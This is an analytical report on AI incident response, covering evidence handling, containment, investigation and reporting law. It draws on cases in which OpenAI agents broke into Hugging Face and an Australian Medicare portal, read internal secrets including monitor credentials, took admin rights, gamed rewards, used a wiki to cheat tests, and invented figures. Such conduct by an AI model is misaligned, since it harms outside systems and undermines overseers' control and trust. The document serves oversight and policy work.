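Privacy settings shorten the record further. Microsoft points out that AI systems often keep few logs, for limited periods, and with anonymised inputs. Anonymised inputs may be enough to reproduce a fault, but they can prevent investigators from telling whether forty failures came from one person. Microsoft recommends reconciling privacy with investigators' needs before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest treating the logs as an archive of sensitive data, with strict access, time limits and masking where feasible. They note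 that logs an organisation cannot legally keep are of no use to investigators.

### The CoSAI playbooks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, gives advice on both evidence and containment in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework adapts NIST's general incident guide to AI and includes six sample playbooks, which are step-by-step workflows that software can partly automate.

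The framework's summary includes failures with no adversary, such as declining accuracy, biased decisions and harmful output, and it recommends playbooks for bias and for drift. Its working categories also include an agent taking unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when the user says thanks. But in the triage step, responders classify incidents by "AI attack categories", so someone who follows it literally would classify the curtain incident as an attack.

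The sample playbooks assume an attack more strongly. They cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two ways of corrupting an agent's memory, manipulated tags in a document store, and the theft of cloud credentials. In five of them, responders or software check for signs of the attack. If they find none, the workflow ends without the step that records the incident. The playbook for poisoned training data ends after a manual review, whatever the reviewer finds.

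Suppose an assistant sends out a customer's file to close a support ticket, and responders misclassify the incident as an attack. Following the prompt-injection playbook, they would scan the inputs for known adversarial patterns, find none and stop. They would not save the context, suspend the mail program or refer the case to the model's developers, so the assistant could send another file the next day.

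CoSAI's general advice on evidence is better. It recommends making forensic copies before containment, including the state of the document index and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It also recommends keeping the raw output and maintaining the chain of custody. These steps would help investigators whatever the cause. But the same table lists resetting memory and purging conversation history as containment measures for models with memory, so a hurried responder could start with those and erase evidence before copying it.

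The playbooks do not all follow the advice. In one of the two memory playbooks, analysts receive a snapshot of the memory before anyone deletes an entry. In the tag playbook, staff clean the tags and rebuild the index without first saving the old one. In the prompt-injection playbook, staff may remove content from a retrieved document before the security team receives an alert.

CoSAI's forensic questions have a similar bias. They cover whether someone got past the safeguards, whether an attacker altered prompts, and whether sensitive data could have leaked to an attacker. They also cover unexpected harmful content, which would catch a spontaneous failure, but not rewards, training or recent changes. The framework does include design flaws and operational failures in its post-incident review, but some of the evidence about them may be gone by then.

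This emphasis suits the framework's stated purpose of reducing harm from people exploiting AI systems, but it causes difficulty if an organisation has no other playbook. Replacing the "end" of the negative branch with two steps, saving the evidence and opening a fault inquiry, would fix much of this. More such playbooks are likely. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but the ranking came from the experts consulted.

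### Containment that suits every cause

Responders can limit the harm even if their first classification is wrong by starting with steps that are useful whatever the cause: suspending the system's tools, taking a snapshot before repairing anything, revoking credentials, and keeping the affected model version.

Microsoft advises containing an incident before investigating it, whereas CoSAI advises making copies before containment. The two are compatible if responders distinguish blocking from repair. Disconnecting an assistant from its mail program stops it from sending emails without altering its memory or documents, so responders can do this first when harm is continuing. Anything that deletes, resets or replaces part of the system should wait until the copies are made.

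Suspending tools prevents the assistant from acting on a stranger's instruction, an employee's order or its own mistaken plan. Responders should pause the assistant instead of closing its session, because closing it might discard the context. Suspending tools does not stop misuse that needs only text, such as writing a fraudster's script, so responders may also have to suspend an account.

Containment is less disruptive when responders can shut off only the affected part of a system. Meghnagi and colleagues say that shutting down a customer-facing assistant may be the safest choice but also an expensive one. They recommend being able to revoke one connector within minutes without redeploying the whole application, a capability engineers have to build and rehearse beforehand. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also do damage, for example by leaving a customer database split between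 two places. The Saudi plant's safety controllers could bring it to a safe state automatically, and each outage still lasted about a week. Many agents have no equivalent safe state, so their owners need to decide in advance how to stop them.

A snapshot should include the context, the text of retrieved documents, the agent's memory, the settings and the tool records. Adding a digital fingerprint to each file lets later investigators check that nobody has changed it. Saving records took the fewest resources of any precaution in the earlier invoice example, but it still uses storage and staff time. If the team does it before containment, the harm continues in the meantime. The snapshot also creates another collection of customers' data, which may include stolen passwords, so the team has to restrict access and set a deletion date.

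**Revoking credentials** locks out an intruder who depends on them and disables any password an agent has picked up. It will not change the model's behaviour, and it stops a dishonest employee only if nobody gives him a replacement. The main drawback is that other programs using the same credentials stop working, which can spread the outage well beyond the assistant. Giving each tool its own credential reduces this problem. An intruder who loses one password may hurry to use the rest, so it is safer to save the access records and then revoke all suspect credentials together. The Saudi case is a reason to check the phone numbers and other recovery details on each account too.

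**Keeping the model version** means taking it out of service without deleting it. Investigators can then replay the incident on the model that failed and look for poisoned training or an unintended change. A developer pays for storage, hardware to run replays, and guarding a copy that may be dangerous. A customer who rents a model usually cannot save a copy, but can record the exact version, ask the provider to retain it, and run the most important replays while it is still available. The provider may refuse or charge for this unless the contract covers it.

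All four steps fit the first of Microsoft's three stages of remediation, in which responders try to reduce active harm within an hour. Over the next 24 hours, they use automation to extend the measures to thousands of related items, and they fix the source later. A wrong classification can do particular damage in the second stage, because automation repeats the mistake. For example, a filter built from an attacker's wording will let through every ordinary request that makes a faulty model misbehave.

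Microsoft also recommends a monitoring period after each stage, since one successful test is weak evidence about a model whose answers vary. Responders can use this period to restore the tools one at a time, each with a new credential. If the harm returns, they will know which tool was involved, and the others will still be disconnected.

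## Who is called in to investigate

Anyone with the right access can suspend an assistant's tools, but finding the cause of an incident takes people who can interpret the relevant evidence. The first classification usually determines who is called in. Security staff, and often the police, investigate attacks, while the account enforcement team investigates misuse. Engineers investigate spontaneous failures, sometimes with alignment researchers, who study why models do things their developers did not intend.

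| First classification | Who usually investigates | What they can see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Security staff and outside forensic firms | Logins, network traffic, altered files, stolen credentials | Training that taught a model to look for ways out |
| Attack | Police and prosecutors | Records they can compel others to produce, such as who rented a server | Harm with no human suspect |
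| Misuse | Account-abuse team | Conversations, payment details, links between accounts | A flaw open to every user, or an account holder who is a victim |
| Spontaneous failure | Model and software engineers | Versions, settings, change history, results of replays | An intruder behind the change |
| Spontaneous failure | Alignment researchers | A model's written reasoning and how its behaviour developed in training | Stolen passwords and an intruder's ways back in |

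These are generalisations from a few public cases, and in a small company one person may do all five jobs. The events at Hugging Face show how much the choice of investigator can matter. In early July 2026, OpenAI's security staff treated the compromise of the package server like any other intrusion, and the research model behind much of the activity was back in testing within days. OpenAI dealt with the model itself only after linking its agents to the events at Hugging Face. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads using that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model.

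OpenAI then reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of training and test runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it into its answer and earned a reward. Another agent had to give a post a particular time on a practice social media site that had no control for this. The agent took administrator rights over its machine and used them to change the time. Nobody could have learned about either case from Hugging Face's network logs.

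Engineers measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the intrusion. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This gives developers a practical change to make, but it would not show whether an outsider had planted anything.

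Security staff still had work that researchers could easily have overlooked. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. A researcher might see this as one more example of a model exceeding its task and not think to replace the secrets or check whether anyone could have tampered with the monitor, as a security engineer would.

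### OpenAI's escalation protocol

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". Recognising and handling such behaviour may take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The company is therefore adding a misalignment protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

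The protocol will specify severity-based triggers, which teams must join the response, and who decides when to notify outsiders who may be affected. If an agent bypasses another company's security, staff can call in both security and alignment specialists before agreeing whether the cause is an intruder or a disobedient model.

This addresses a weakness in the June and July response, when different people at OpenAI held different parts of the evidence. How well it works will depend on details OpenAI was still developing when it published its technical report in August, such as which behaviour belongs at which severity level. Bringing in four specialist teams can also slow a decision unless one named person has the authority to make it.

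OpenAI sensibly divided the work of its outside investigators by skill. CrowdStrike, a security company retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, helped to validate key findings and identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour and published their own report. Neither job, as OpenAI describes them, was an independent inquiry into why staff had let the tests continue. OpenAI is reviewing its handling of alignment incidents itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the repairs.

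### What a company has to report

The cause of an incident does not always affect a company's reporting duties. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a personal data breach includes both accidental and unlawful disclosure. If a customer's file reaches the wrong person, the company normally has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator, whether a thief or a routing fault sent the file. The company does not have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

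Laws written for advanced AI apply more narrowly. California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training. New York's RAISE Act covers similar developers. The EU AI Act sets separate reporting duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. A voluntary EU code of practice gives makers of general-purpose models more detailed deadlines.

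| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury; loss of control that does so; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
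| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, meaning one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same kinds of serious incident | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, with the postponed high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028 |
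| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for most other harm | Published July 2025; binds only signatories |

None of these rules requires the developer to decide first whether an incident was an attack, misuse or spontaneous failure, but the cause can affect which trigger applies. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to physical harm. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, the incident is reportable even if nobody is harmed, provided that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

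*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies this deception clause as the only trigger in SB 53 or the EU AI Act that clearly applies before harm has occurred. The paper criticises the reliance on confirmed harm because a developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or discover that a model has been stolen, without ever learning what happened next. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

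They also object that California's catastrophic-risk threshold is too high. It requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would not meet it. The EU Act's threshold is vague, because the developers it covers have to recognise "serious harm" to health without a measurable standard for what counts as serious.

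The Hugging Face intrusion would be a difficult case under SB 53. It led to no known deaths or injuries, so the deception clause is the most plausible trigger. The agents had tried to fool an automated scorer and evade security checks, but in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is different from subverting the company's own controls, or that the behaviour did not show a catastrophic risk.

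#### Unreleased models and changing classifications

European reporting duties may not cover a model that its developer never released. The Next Web points out that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model that drove the intrusion. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. One ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied or read rows from private datasets. The Act might cover part of the incident if the damage met the Act's definition of serious harm and the test version of Sol counted as the model on the market.

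SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so keeping a model internal does not by itself remove the duty to report incidents. A developer could have to report an incident under California law and have no corresponding duty in Europe.

A reporting deadline can also start late when an incident is reclassified. California's deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and the EU code's runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Developers who mistake their own agent's break-in for an outsider's may honestly believe that they have nothing to report. New York's law leaves less room for delay, because its 72-hour deadline can start running once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe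 that an incident has occurred.

The EU code also asks signatories to send further reports while a serious incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This suits incidents whose cause is uncertain, because the developer can report the harm promptly and correct the explanation later.

### The Medicare portal

At about 4 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

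The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tips from the public. OpenAI explained that one of its models had made the server carry out instructions without using an account or password, had read internal program files and settings, and had created a test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff did not notice the email until their daily check of the mailbox on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later.

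After the weekend, the agency's security team began checking whether the vulnerability was real. The team confirmed that it was on 15 September and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

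Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way. The widely reported delay of almost three months runs from the break-in, but OpenAI knew about the incident for about four weeks of that time, and those four weeks are the delay it has to explain. None of these accounts attributes that delay to how OpenAI classified the incident. The choice of mailbox contributed to the further day and a half before anyone at Services Australia read the email, but that was a problem with where the notice was sent, not with how the incident was classified.

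The incident could accurately be described as either unintended model behavior or a cybersecurity incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its models "took actions we did not intend" during an internal evaluation. The Australian Signals Directorate led a cybersecurity investigation, which also examined whether the agent had interacted with systems at three other public bodies. Australian investigators could inspect the portal for altered files, but they needed OpenAI's help to learn the agent's instructions and reasoning.

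### The German wiki

OpenAI has said that how the incident was classified affected its disclosure in the case of DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents, which had used the wiki as a message board and to cheat in tests. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

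OpenAI officials had known about the "wiki incident" for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints OpenAI's explanation that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and discussed it in research publications. The company said that misalignment had damaged security at Hugging Face, so OpenAI followed its usual plan for security incidents and announced its role the day after identifying it. It considered the wiki activity similar to misalignment it had already described. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI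 did not think the activity was a security incident.

This is good evidence that the label influenced OpenAI's decision not to tell the public, though the Reuters account suggests that pressure from the larger incident may have mattered too. The classification is defensible for the wiki, because editing an open wiki does not require a break-in. It is less convincing for OpenAI, because Gulf News reports that the agents' posts to external sites breached safety controls, which a security team would want to investigate. It is also unclear from OpenAI's statement whether it had told the wiki's operator, who had an interest in the matter whatever researchers called it.

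On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can now flag a case. Safety and alignment teams investigate what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside OpenAI, then decide whether to disclose it. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc".

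The framework gives alignment staff a regular way to publish incidents that are not security breaches, but it sets no timetable for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face intrusion would have counted as complex, a category intended particularly for cases involving third parties. An investigation may need more time, but an affected company needs to replace its passwords long before the final report. A separate deadline for notifying affected companies privately would deal with this.

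One of the six reports also shows how little an outsider can learn from the misalignment label. A model asked for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use) and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it invented them. OpenAI's researchers can study this as misalignment, but the owner of a key would need to treat the key as stolen.

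### When an incident should cross borders

Gomez, Harré and colleagues propose a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It applies eight criteria in order and produces one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

The first criterion is whether AI helped cause the incident and how confident investigators are of this. The second removes subjects that existing rules exclude, such as military uses. The third requires immediate escalation, even if no harm is confirmed, for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control.

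Other incidents are assessed against the five remaining criteria. The fourth groups cases with the same root cause, so that responders can assess many small harms together. The fifth covers the kind and severity of harm. The last three cover whether containment needs several countries, whether permanent damage in one country would affect others, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness elsewhere. Investigators do not have to establish that an adversary was involved, so they could use the same procedure for both a criminal's use of a model and an agent's unprompted break-in.

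Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten real or structured incidents. For each one, they worked out what evidence would have been available at different times and which criterion would have triggered a response. They also varied the facts to see what would change the result.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using AI; mass non-consensual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; poisoning of data in a system of several models |
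| Alert | A database exposure on a platform for agents; strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting with AI; failure to pass on a credible warning sign |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. Both the deepfakes and the psychological harm were escalated because cases were grouped, since each image or conversation fell below the threshold by itself. At its peak, Grok was generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and assessing each one separately would have missed the scale of the harm.

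Severity was harder to judge. Under the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the required level in any single category. The researchers still placed both under "escalate" because they considered the harm in aggregate. Another team applying the scale literally might have reached a different result. The researchers were also testing their own framework, and ten selected incidents cannot show how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

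They also found that the framework, like current law, doesn't deal well with harm that has no distinct beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of risk such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that figure triggered escalation every week, escalation would no longer signal anything unusual. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing what banks do with fraud, which is to compare it with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. Developers would first need to agree on what to count.

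### The aviation handover rule

Several authorities may investigate the same incident, and US aviation law sets which one has priority. Under section 1131 of title 49 of the US Code, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the probable cause of accidents, normally has priority over other federal agencies. The NTSB must give up priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, in consultation with the board's chair, determines that circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act and notifies the board. The NTSB may still continue its own investigation.

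The law also covers cases where a crime is only suspected. If a federal law enforcement agency notifies the NTSB of its suspicion, the board must work with it to preserve the evidence, though the board still leads the investigation. Agencies must exchange relevant information promptly.

Congress added the handover in 2000. In 1996, TWA Flight 800 had exploded off New York, and the FBI spent 16 months investigating a possible bomb or missile before suspending its inquiry. The NTSB eventually attributed the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank, probably ignited by a short circuit. If safety investigators had stopped work during the FBI's inquiry, they might have lost much of the time they needed to find the fault.

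AI investigators could usefully adopt the aviation rule that a criminal inquiry takes priority without ending the safety inquiry. Police could get first access to evidence about a suspect while engineers continued to examine the model. But the rule assumes that evidence of a crime means a person is responsible. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have met the test for criminal priority on 16 July, when the company had evidence of stolen credentials but did not know the source of the intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The statute has no procedure for returning priority to the safety board, and an AI version would need one.

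The rule also depends on having a safety board. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, whereas METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's invitation and within a scope that OpenAI set. Unlike an aircraft after most accidents, an agent may still be running when investigators arrive, so its operator has to contain it immediately, whoever leads the inquiry. A domestic rule also could not have settled whether OpenAI or the Australian Signals Directorate had priority.

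Parallel inquiries also complicate legal privilege, which protects confidential work with lawyers. The Next Web reports that 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve documents and that Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. Having CrowdStrike assist its lawyers may let OpenAI withhold some of the analysis from such requests. This can help staff speak candidly, but other companies then find it harder to learn from the findings. The protection is not certain. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach, although the bank had commissioned it through its lawyers.

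Privilege can protect a lawyer's communications about an incident, but it does not make the underlying facts secret. Companies could keep the logs, transcripts and model versions in a shared evidence store and have lawyers commission analysis separately. Each team would work on copies, and one custodian would record who received what.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check a company's account of motive, but the traces may contain working passwords and attack code. Giving investigators controlled access would be safer while those remain usable. The model itself is harder to share. OpenAI moved the research model's saved versions into restricted storage, so they should survive for later tests, but an outside team would need the company's permission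 or a legal order to run them.
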